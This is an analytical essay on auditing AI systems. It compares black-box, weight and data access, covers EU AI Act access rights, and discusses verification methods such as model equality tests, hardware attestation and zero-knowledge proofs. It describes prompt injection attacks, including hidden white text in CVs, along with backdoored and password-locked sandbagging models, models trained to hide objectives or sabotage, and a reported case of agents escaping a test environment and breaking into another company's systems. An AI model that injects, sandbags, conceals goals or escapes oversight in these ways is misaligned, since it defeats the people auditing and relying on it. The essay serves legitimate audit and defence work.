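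Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared the two approaches on 80 combinations of a user's task and a planted task. On Qwen3-4B, GCG, which uses the weights, succeeded 24.1% of the time. TAP, which only needs to query the system, succeeded 45.2% of the time. It uses a language model to write an injection and revise it based on the agent's response. The comparison somewhat favours TAP, because GPT-5 wrote its attacks and could reword the whole injection, while GCG only changed the tokens around a fixed sentence. Still, an auditor with a customer account and a good attacking model would have done better than one who had the weights and relied on GCG.

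Casper and colleagues also pointed out that some of the best attacks on closed models came from running a gradient attack on an open model and reusing the result. This method no longer seems dependable, because injections that Hofer and colleagues optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An auditor therefore can't rely on an open model as a stand-in for the one under audit.

Gradient attacks are improving, though. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new attack algorithms, mostly by recombining and tuning old ones. The best one succeeded on all 50 test instructions against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injections, compared with 82% for the best earlier algorithm after tuning. But the attack only had to make the model print "Hacked", which is much easier than steering an agent through several actions. The comparison also left out attacks written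 by language models, such as the search that Nasr and colleagues used. That search had already beaten a defence also called Meta-SecAlign on a harder benchmark, without gradients.

The best reason to run gradient attacks on a language model may be that they find different failures. These attacks tend to produce gibberish, which people and language models rarely try as input. An applicant could easily hide gibberish in a CV by pasting it in white text.

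Gradients are more useful for an X-ray classifier, but an auditor shouldn't rely on them alone. Some defences make the gradient uninformative without removing the weakness, so a gradient attack fails and the model looks robust. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) therefore combines gradient attacks with Square Attack, which needs only queries. It makes random changes to the input and keeps those that help the attack. In *Square Attack* (2019), this method found weaknesses that gradient attacks had missed in some image models.

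For credit scoring, how much gradients help an auditor depends on the claim being tested. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports that query-only attacks on models trained to predict credit card approvals succeeded about 96% of the time against XGBoost, which is built from decision trees, and 97% against logistic regression. Earlier gradient attacks on neural networks for the same task had succeeded 80% and 97% of the time. However, *TabAttackBench* (2025) notes that attacks designed to use few queries usually struggle to find small changes. If the provider claims that a 2% change in stated income can't flip a decision, an attack that halves the income doesn't refute the claim. An auditor with gradients is more likely to find a change small enough to refute it.

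The auditor also has to keep the attack realistic. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) blocked the gradient for every feature a borrower can't change, so the attack never produced an impossible borrower. Decision trees have no useful gradient, but an auditor who holds the model can read its thresholds. If a branch splits at an income of €30,000, the auditor can test incomes just above and below that figure.

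### Retraining a copy as a stress test

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, propose testing language models by altering their weights or activations to try to bring out a behaviour. If the behaviour still doesn't appear, a prompt alone probably won't bring it out either.

Researchers tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that used only inputs and six that tampered with the model. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60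 of the 65.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate, but not that it sets an upper limit, since five models did worse against the private attack. The 65 models also have much in common, because all derive from the same small model and all but one are snapshots taken during training with eight methods.

The estimate can also be far too cautious. After unlearning with the most successful method, the model scored 26% on a four-option multiple-choice test, about the same as guessing. The best input attack raised this to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. The 28% score is the better guide to what users could extract if the provider keeps its weights secure, but the 66% score is the better guide if someone might steal or publish them.

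Fine-tuning probably reveals very little about prompt injection. If an auditor fine-tuned a copy of the CV assistant on a few dozen examples in which it obeys hidden instructions, the copy would almost certainly learn to obey them, but that wouldn't show that an applicant could make the original do so. Fine-tuning is better suited to testing claims that a provider has removed something. If the provider says further training has eliminated the backdoor, an auditor could briefly fine-tune a copy on unrelated text and check whether the certificate raises scores again. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tampering attacks and measurements, which should make such tests easier to repeat.

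The evidence for attacking activations is weaker. A model's vulnerability to these attacks correlated with its vulnerability to the known input attacks, but less strongly with its vulnerability to the institute's private attack. Adding tampering results to input-attack results raised the correlation with a model's worst case only modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83.

Retraining can also reveal abilities that a model conceals during tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to identify those two. After up to 160 hours of querying the models and analysing their activations, it classified one of the five correctly. When it could also retrain the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random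 guessing.

Retraining on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every model that was deliberately underperforming, but it sometimes improved models that weren't. An auditor can therefore use fine-tuning to find out what a model is capable of, though the result doesn't show whether anyone was hiding that capability.

### Searching for a planted objective

The most cited test of different kinds of access is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this training.

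| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Inspected activations, which led to revealing documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Inspected activations and used prompts to bring out odd behaviour | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but only queried the model in practice | Found keywords through queries, then searched the data | 10 |
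| 4 | Queries only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

The table is weaker evidence for the value of access to weights than it appears, because the three successful teams also had the training data. All three solved the problem by finding fictional documents about the graders' supposed biases, which made up one in 10,000 documents in the main set of training text. Team 3 did this without using the weights.

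Teams 1 and 2 inspected the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that each tend to respond to one topic. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning would have led Team 1 to the same training documents. The exercise is therefore better evidence for access to training data than for access to weights. Access to the data may also have helped more than it usually would, because the documents described the biases outright, which a false hiring record wouldn't do.

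Each condition had only one team, so the team members' skill could also explain some of the difference. Team 4 came from outside Anthropic and had one day less for the second part of the exercise.

In later exercises, querying models has mostly worked better than using their weights. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent tools to investigate 56 models with planted behaviours. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified about 37% of the behaviours. The best tools, which had another model write a wide range of prompts, raised this to over 50% using only queries. Tools that used the weights helped mainly with the easier models, although one raised the success rate for a particular behaviour from 0% to 88%.

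Some of this gap may come from the agent rather than the tools. The agent often failed to use good evidence from the tools, and an experienced person might have done better. An auditor who buys an interpretability tool should ask whether people or agents reach more correct conclusions with it, because they may fail to use even accurate clues.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier exercise, in which a human auditor correctly distinguished three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work from two that weren't. The auditor spent under two hours reviewing material from about 2,100 automated test conversations per model. The automated system's summary flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the averages obscured it. None of the models had been trained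 to hide, so the result is only weak evidence about whether an audit would catch a careful saboteur.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, provide the most systematic comparison. They trained lie detectors for four language models and scored them by how often they ranked a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors trained on 3,000 example replies without access to the models' internals averaged 0.90. Adding the activations from one layer raised the average to 0.98, and with those activations, detectors trained on only 100 examples still averaged 0.92. Further layers added almost nothing on average, so grey-box access may be enough for detecting lies.

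However, the best-equipped detectors averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not seen in training, and for one kind, more access made them worse. In measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries helped much more than access to internals did, which makes sense because the answer depends only on the model's outputs.

The argument Casper and colleagues make for inspection also depends on what the auditor finds. They give the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. If nothing in the activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, the model can't treat them differently on that basis. But finding such a distinction wouldn't prove that the model acts on it. The CV assistant's activations, for example, will almost certainly reflect an applicant's sex if the CV includes a first name, whether or not sex affects the score.

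### What the weights add for each attack

For prompt injection, an auditor with access to a model's internals may gain more from measuring attacks precisely than from finding new ones. A language model picks each token at random according to probabilities it has calculated. Suppose a hidden sentence makes the assistant give a score above 90 once in 2,000 runs. Someone with a customer account would need about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing such a score at least once, whereas an auditor who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely it is from a single run. One run is enough only if the assistant writes the score before the summary, because otherwise the score may depend on which summary the model happened to write.

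An auditor cannot tell from the weights whether the document reader passes white text to the model, which filters are running or what tools the model can use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least black-box access, partly because queries show how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who finds an attack using the weights should therefore also try it through an ordinary customer account.

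An auditor with access to the weights can check for data poisoning by running trigger scanners and comparing the fine-tuned model with its base, within the limits set by the undetectability proofs. The weights don't show who added the invented candidates to the archive, so the auditor also needs the records and the log of edits to establish that.

The two kinds of access are most useful together. An auditor who suspects the certificate could retrain the base model on the archive without the records that mention it. If the new copy no longer rewards the certificate, those records probably caused the behaviour. Retraining requires the base model's weights, the data and the training code. A provider that only rents the base model from another firm may not be able to supply the weights.

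Access to the weights helps an auditor least with claims about model extraction. The auditor can use them to compare a copy with the original on any number of CVs without setting off the provider's alarms. But whether a competitor could collect enough scores to make that copy depends on the API, the checks on new customers and the monitoring logs. Each additional person with access to the weights also increases the risk of theft.

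Auditors should specify exactly what access they need, because people use the same terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, system prompts, stored documents and records of tool use, but not the weights. A provider could offer "grey-box access" in that sense without showing any of the model's internals.

### When the law gives access

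Developers still largely decide which outsiders see their models' internals, and Brundage and colleagues describe such access as "highly limited". The AI Act gives three kinds of public or authorised body a right to greater access. The table summarises the Act as adopted in 2024, so readers who need the exact wording may want to check the text as amended in July 2026.

| Body | Deepest access | Main conditions |
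|---|---|---|
| Notified body (Annex VII) | The trained model, including its relevant parameters | Necessary to assess conformity, all other reasonable means exhausted and insufficient, reasoned request |
| Market surveillance authority (Article 74) | Source code | Necessary to assess conformity, checks based on data and documents exhausted or insufficient, reasoned request |
| European Commission, through its AI Office (Article 92) | A general-purpose model, through an API or other technical means, including source code | Other information is insufficient to judge compliance, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks |

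Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities can get training, validation and test data much more easily than weights. They are entitled to full access to the data where it is relevant and necessary for their work, remotely if appropriate. Given the results of the exercise by Marks and colleagues, the right to the data may be more valuable than the right to the weights.

Annex VII explicitly covers parameters, but it doesn't apply to the CV assistant because hiring systems don't need a notified body. Article 74 applies, but it mentions source code rather than parameters. A provider could argue that it doesn't cover weights because they are numbers produced by training, not code that anyone wrote. General EU product law also lets authorities demand technical information and buy products under a cover identity. An inspector could perhaps use a cover identity to open an ordinary customer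 account and submit a CV with white text before asking for anything confidential.

Article 92 could apply to the general-purpose model underneath the assistant. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and can fine a developer that refuses access. Article 92 does not give the assistant's provider a right to inspect the model.

The law allows deep access only as a last resort, to protect trade secrets and avoid burdening companies unnecessarily. This is reasonable when a simpler check can settle the matter, as it usually can for a missing filter, but it works badly for hidden problems. If a backdoor is well made, the documents look complete and the tests find nothing wrong, so nothing suggests that those checks were insufficient. The rule in the PIP breast implant case had the same weakness.

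A notified body assessing X-ray software could argue in its reasoned request that queries aren't a sufficient check for backdoors if the company that trained the model might be dishonest, because even unlimited queries can't rule out every backdoor. A scan of the weights can't either, so the argument wouldn't justify requesting them in every case, but it would when the auditor has a specific test in mind that requires them.

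Smaller providers may also have less paperwork for an authority to check, since the 2026 amendment simplifies their documentation duties (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A thinner technical file could make it easier for an authority to show that documents alone aren't enough.

### Secure rooms and supervised interfaces

To keep the weights from leaking, a provider can have auditors work in a secure room at its offices, on computers from which they can't copy the files. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors to visit facilities in person. They also suggest that a company's employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit those employees.

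The alternative is a supervised interface. The auditor submits a test, the provider runs it on the model using its own computers, and the auditor receives the results but never the weights. If the auditor can run any white-box method this way, Casper and colleagues call it "de facto white-box access". In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones. This would suit the CV assistant, whose training data contains real applicants' personal details.

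An auditor working through an interface could still reconstruct parts of the weights if it returns the right combinations of internal numbers, much as Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of commercial models from their outputs. The provider will therefore want to refuse some requests, and Casper and colleagues propose a procedure for settling such disputes. Without one, the provider could refuse any inconvenient test by calling it a security risk.

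The auditor also has to trust that the interface runs the real model. Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Their detectors did no better than guessing when given only yes-or-no answers. With access to the model's internals, the detectors scored about 0.7 on the same scale as the lie detectors, averaged over different amounts of data and computing power. That is better than guessing but too unreliable to prove fraud from one answer. The simulation also used only tiny classifiers with five inputs.

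An auditor in a secure room can run the model directly, but the provider might still have supplied a different version from the one it sells. To check this, the auditor can run the same few hundred CVs through the supplied model and a customer account, then compare the scores. Small random differences are normal, but a consistent gap would need an explanation.

An auditor can work at a developer's offices and still have no access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks, along with information they can't verify. Goyal and colleagues describe how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers could investigate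 only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They couldn't query the main model involved, so in that respect they had less access than the CV assistant's customers, who can query the model they use.

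## Whether publishing the weights makes claims easier to verify

If OpenAI had published the model's weights, the researchers who visited its offices could have queried the model without asking the company. Anyone can download open weights, and some large companies now release them for commercial reasons. In late October 2026, the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December.

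The CV assistant's provider must therefore decide whether to build on a downloaded model or rent a closed one, and whether to publish its own fine-tuned weights or keep them private. Using a downloaded model and publishing the fine-tuned weights could each help an auditor, but for different reasons.

People often call models with published weights "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of that term, also expects developers to release the code and describe the training data in detail. Confidential access may show a great deal to a few people, but it shows nothing to anyone else.

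| | Open weights | Open source | Confidential access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check | Anyone with suitable computers | Anyone with suitable computers | People the provider or the law admits |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | If the terms allow |
| Training code | Often not | Yes | If the terms allow |
| Training data | Usually not | A detailed description, sometimes the data | If the terms allow |
| Filters, settings and logs of the live service | No | Rarely | If the terms allow |

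### The argument for publication

Supporters of publishing the weights argue that anyone can test the model, others can repeat the tests, a hash can show exactly which version they tested, and the vendor can't choose who tests it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that open models should be safer because many people can scrutinise them. A year later he said Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

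Publishing the weights also lets auditors keep their tests secret, because they can download the model and run the tests in private. If the tests run on the provider's own servers, the provider can see the attacks and train the model to resist those particular ones before the next audit.

Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened unfavourable findings. Publishing the weights helps with the first problem, since a sceptic can run a new evaluation, but it doesn't reveal what the company's own evaluation found.

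Even when the weights are published, fairly few people may be able to test the model. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 8 billion parameters runs on one. Testing also depends on someone being interested enough to do it, and a little-known CV screener might attract no testers.

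There is better evidence that it matters who chooses the critics. In the Gray Swan competition, one family of attacks told the model that it was in a simulated environment with a control panel. With minimal changes, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 of them in their sample of successful attacks, all written by one participant. A vendor that picked five of the 464 participants at random would have had about a 1% chance of including that person.

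But that participant didn't have the weights of the closed models. The benefit came from letting many people try, which a provider can also do by running a public competition on its API. The provider would still set the rules and could close the competition if the results became embarrassing, but it can't stop people from testing a model they have already downloaded.

### What a hash identifies

A hash can identify a weight file just as it can identify a dataset. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, for a file of any size. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file.

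The CV assistant's provider could print the hash of its weight file in the instructions for use. A tester would download the file, check that its hash matches, and record the hash in the report. A second tester could then use the hash to confirm that they are attacking the same weights, even years later. Testers can't be sure of this with a model rented through an API, because the vendor may change or withdraw it.

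The hash also makes it easier to tell when a finding is out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. If an auditor's conclusion applies only to weights with a particular hash, it clearly doesn't cover a retrained model.

Testers need more than the right weights file to repeat a test, though. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites experiments in which changing the software that ran a model changed its outputs, even with the same weights and settings. Testers therefore need to record the software version and the sampling settings. They also need to repeat each attack many times, because models respond partly at random. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

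A bigger limitation is that a hash can identify a file but can't show which model a service is running. Someone who runs the model can check the file before loading it, but the CV assistant's customers receive only a summary and a score. The provider could publish one set of weights and use another, to save money or because an engineer forgot to update a server. To find out, a customer needs some way to check that the summary and score came from the published weights.

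### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

In a model equality test, an auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of replies differ. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, the auditor mixes all the replies, splits them at random into two new groups and measures the difference again, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the differences between the random groups, the service is probably not running the same model in the same way.

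Text alone often doesn't reveal a cheaper substitute. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to distinguish models from quantised versions, which store each weight with fewer bits and cost less to run. On smaller models, the equality test detected the switch less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than its false alarm rate. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style were right between 49% and 52% of the time, about as good as chance. In earlier research, similar classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time.

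A quantised model might give nearly the same scores as the original on honest CVs but react differently to a hidden instruction, so a switch that is hard to detect could still be harmful. Cai and colleagues also point out that a provider can send only some requests to the substitute, or recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the real model. An auditor should therefore test the CV assistant with new CVs that look like ordinary ones.

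Auditors who can run the model themselves can use a more sensitive test, described in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). It compares one reply per prompt from the service with many replies that the auditor generates locally, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). The auditor ranks the replies using the model's probabilities. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so too many high or low ranks suggest a substitute. For the same number of queries, this test detected substitutes more reliably than the equality test, including when only some replies came from the substitute.

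Open weights let any auditor make that local copy. For a closed model, *AgentProv* (2026) suggests using the vendor's official API as the reference when checking a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this with three unofficial resellers and found that what one of them sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from the official versions. This method can't catch a vendor whose own API runs the wrong model. A regulator could have one auditor hold a confidential copy of the weights to check for that, so checking the service doesn't require publishing them.

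A pass is weak evidence that the service is faithful, because it applies only to the prompts and the number of replies tested. A failure is also hard to interpret. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) explains that a customer tests the whole service rather than the weights alone, and that the text of the replies can't show which component changed or whether anyone changed it deliberately. For the CV assistant, a fair comparison would require the same document reader, filters and fixed instructions on both sides. Otherwise the auditor might accuse the provider of switching models when it had only edited a prompt.

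### Signed statements from hardware

Hardware attestation gives more direct evidence. It is a signed statement by a chip about which software and model it is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it to connect an audit to the service that customers later use, without publishing the model or the tests. Their method relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed and encrypted part of a computer that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. It works in four steps:

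1. The chip signs a hash of the software loaded in the environment, using a key that nobody can extract. The provider and the auditor check this signature.
2. The provider uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted tests.
3. The software runs the tests and publishes the result, with a signature that ties it to the hashes of the model and the tests.
4. When a customer uses the service, an environment of the same kind checks that the model has the audited hash, and signs each reply.

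The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's cloud computers, with 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. Because the protected environment had little memory and no graphics chip, the researchers had to quantise the model to four bits per weight, and it produced 1.84 tokens per second. Without quantisation, the model produced 202 tokens per second on an ordinary graphics chip. Accuracy on a general knowledge test was 51.4% in the protected environment and 58.9% on the graphics chip.

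Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but their own prices of $5.80 compared with $0.12 per 100,000 tokens suggest about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches an ordinary processor without the protected environment. The researchers expect graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

Everyone has to trust the hardware maker. In the prototype, this was Amazon, which also owned the computers. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its H100 chip's protection covers. That exclusion matters if the provider keeps the chips in its own building, because it would have both the opportunity and the motive to tamper with them.

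Running the audit on hardware from several makers would make readers less dependent on any one maker, because they could choose which signature to trust. But it would also increase the risk of leaking the model and the tests, since an attacker would only need to break one of the environments.

The signature is only as informative as the test. The three benchmarks covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies, so even excellent results would not show whether a system resists hidden instructions in CVs. An auditor could upload a program that searches for injections automatically, but people would find it difficult to revise their attacks as they go, which is how human attackers found weaknesses that automated search missed.

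### Proofs that a model produced a reply

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require anyone to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short fingerprint like a hash, but one that lets the provider later prove facts about the weights without revealing them. It then writes the model's computation as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows weights and intermediate values that satisfy them all.

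Checking each equation would take far too long. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain a common shortcut called the sumcheck protocol. Much of a language model's computation is adding up products, so the provider has to prove that many large sums are correct. In each round, the checker sends a random challenge and the problem shrinks by half. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, after which the checker will almost certainly have caught a false total.

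The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen quickly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with university researchers and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At the speeds Razzaq reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), FlashProve would take about a minute for a single 1,000-token request on one H100 chip, or about nine seconds per request in large batches.

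*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the provider spends about 39 minutes preparing the commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. On graphics chips, generating the proof takes about 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing the reply.

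Few providers would accept that overhead for every CV, but a regulator could ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose the provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests. If an inspector picks 60 past replies at random, there is about a 95% chance that at least one came from the cheaper model, and the provider couldn't produce a valid proof for that reply. On a model the size of Maverick, 60 proofs would take roughly ten minutes on one chip. The provider mustn't know in advance which replies the inspector will pick, and it would have to serve the exact numerical version of the model it committed to.

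The prototype's length limit is a bigger obstacle for the CV assistant than the cost. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and a two-page CV with a job description and the provider's instructions would usually be longer. The startup Attestable reports handling up to 16,000 tokens at 53 tokens per second on a smaller model, but noze found in August that the company hadn't named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat its measurement.

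Errors in the software could also undermine a proof. The FlashProve team proved its main security guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match, so an expert still has to compare them.

Similar proofs can cover fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the CV assistant's fine-tuning took 1,000 steps, the proof would take between 34 and 69 hours. That seems practical for a product that its provider retrains once a year. The proof would show that the provider used the archive it committed to, but that archive would still contain the invented candidates.

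These methods can show that test results and live answers came from the same model while the weights stay private. Publishing the weights is therefore convenient for this purpose but not necessary. None of the methods shows that the model is robust, since a proof that a backdoored model produced a reply is just as valid as any other.

### What the published weights leave out

Even if the CV assistant runs exactly the published weights, many possible faults are in the software around the model, which the weights file doesn't include. A tester who attacks the bare model might find an injection that the real filters block, or miss one that works only because of how the document reader joins two columns.

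If the provider publishes nothing and only the base model is open, outsiders know even less. Thousands of people may have tested the base model, but the provider then trained it further on hiring decisions. That training could have weakened the model's resistance to planted instructions or introduced the certificate backdoor.

The provider could also release its code and instructions, which would help testers reproduce the whole system but would show applicants exactly how the filters work. Outsiders still couldn't see whether the provider had switched off a filter for one large customer, which an auditor with confidential access to the live settings could check in a few minutes.

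The auditing exercise with the planted objective suggested that access to the training data can be more useful than access to the weights, but open-weight releases usually leave the data out. The CV assistant's provider has a good reason to withhold its archive, which contains the personal details of real applicants. It may also need to keep the fine-tuned weights private, because models often reproduce passages they were trained on. The Microsoft scanner for backdoors relies partly on this tendency, and someone who downloads the assistant could try the same technique to recover applicants' details.

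### What attackers gain

Publishing the weights lets anyone practise attacks offline without first extracting a copy of the model. Suppose one candidate injection in 10,000 works. An attacker limited to the 100 tries in the provider's claim has about a 1% chance of finding one that works, while someone who tests 30,000 candidates on a downloaded copy has about a 95% chance.

Users who download the weights can also remove safeguards that depend on the model's training, for instance by fine-tuning it again. The developer can't recall a flawed release, because it doesn't control the copies. It can publish a corrected version, but each firm that uses the old one must notice the correction, test it and install it. The CV assistant's own service is easier to fix, since the provider can replace the weights on its servers whether or not it has published them.

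Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has compared releasing the weights of large models to letting people buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. He was worried about very capable models that could help people do serious harm. A CV screener has no comparable abilities, so the main arguments against publishing its weights are that people could practise attacks on it offline and that applicants' privacy could be compromised.

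Offline practice is more useful to an attacker who has the model that will read the CV. Publishing the fine-tuned weights gives the attacker that model, leaving only the surrounding software unknown. If the provider keeps its model closed, the attacker has to practise on a different one and hope that the attacks transfer.

Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, an open model, and had worked on none of the closed models they tried. They appear to have chosen these attacks to keep the release safe, so the set doesn't show how often attacks on Qwen fail to transfer to closed models.

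The transfer rates from their larger set of successful attacks are more useful:

| Where the attack first succeeded | Where the researchers tried it next | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B, open | Claude Opus 4.5, closed | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, open | Claude Sonnet 4.5, closed | 1% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, open | Models more vulnerable than these two | 25–64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, closed | All the other models | 44–81% |

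The important difference seems to be between strong and weak models rather than between open and closed ones. An attack that beat the most resistant model usually exploited a weakness the others shared, while attacks that beat weak models mostly failed against strong ones. The row for Claude Opus 4.5 is based on only 44 attacks. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which may have inflated the rates.

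This suggests that keeping the weights private gives little protection to a weak model, because attackers can use injections developed on a stronger one. It may protect a strong model better, at least against people who practise only on weaker open models. But as open models become more resistant, attacks that succeed against them may transfer more often. The figures don't cover the most likely case for the CV assistant, in which the attacker practises on the open base model and then attacks the provider's fine-tuned version. I expect attacks to transfer fairly often between such similar models, so the provider should measure how often they do.

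Independent testers get the same unlimited practice, so publication helps defenders too. They may not gain as much as attackers, because a tester has to report a weakness and the provider has to fix it without breaking anything else, while an attacker only has to use it. Many researchers look for weaknesses in a widely used base model, and one fix can benefit thousands of products. But if the system is a CV screener with a few hundred customers, people who sell CV-writing services may well have more reason to search than any researcher does.

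Publishing the weights also lets anyone copy the model without querying it, so a claim that the model resists extraction no longer applies. The provider should say so rather than report that no copying campaign succeeded. It can still make claims about what it hasn't published, such as the scoring rule or the applicants' data. If only the base model is public, the provider can also claim that its fine-tuned version is hard to copy, but testers should let the copier start from the same base model, since a real competitor would.

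### Who has to supply the evidence

The AI Act treats open models more leniently in some respects, but not for high-risk uses. Article 2 exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. Even if the CV assistant's provider published everything under such a licence, it would still have to meet Article 15 and complete the conformity assessment.

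A separate exemption covers developers of general-purpose models. Normally they must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and tell firms that build on the model about its abilities and limits. Article 53 lifts both duties if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use. Some open-weight models don't qualify because their licences restrict who may use them or for what purpose. Developers who qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

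A firm that builds a CV screener on an exempt model therefore gets the weights but may have no right under Article 53 to the documents that a closed model's developer would have to give it. Those documents could be more useful than the weights for answering questions such as where the training data came from and whether the developer tested for poisoning.

Article 25 might help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It exempts open-source components other than general-purpose models, so the duty seems to apply even to a model that anyone can download. It is less clear how a small firm would get a written agreement from a developer it has never contacted.

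The firm that sells the screener is the provider under the Act and has to show that the whole system complies, whatever its supplier gives it. An employer that builds its own screener on a downloaded model, purely for internal use, takes on the same role. Neither can answer a regulator's question about hidden instructions by saying that the base model is open and that others could have tested it.

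Open weights make it easier for such a firm to produce its own evidence. It can record the hash of the base model, scan the file for backdoors before using it, and keep the same version until it has tested a replacement. It can also give an auditor the base model's weights for the retraining test of the hiring archive, which a firm that rents its base model may be unable to do. The auditor can run that test confidentially, so the firm doesn't have to publish its archive or its fine-tuned model.
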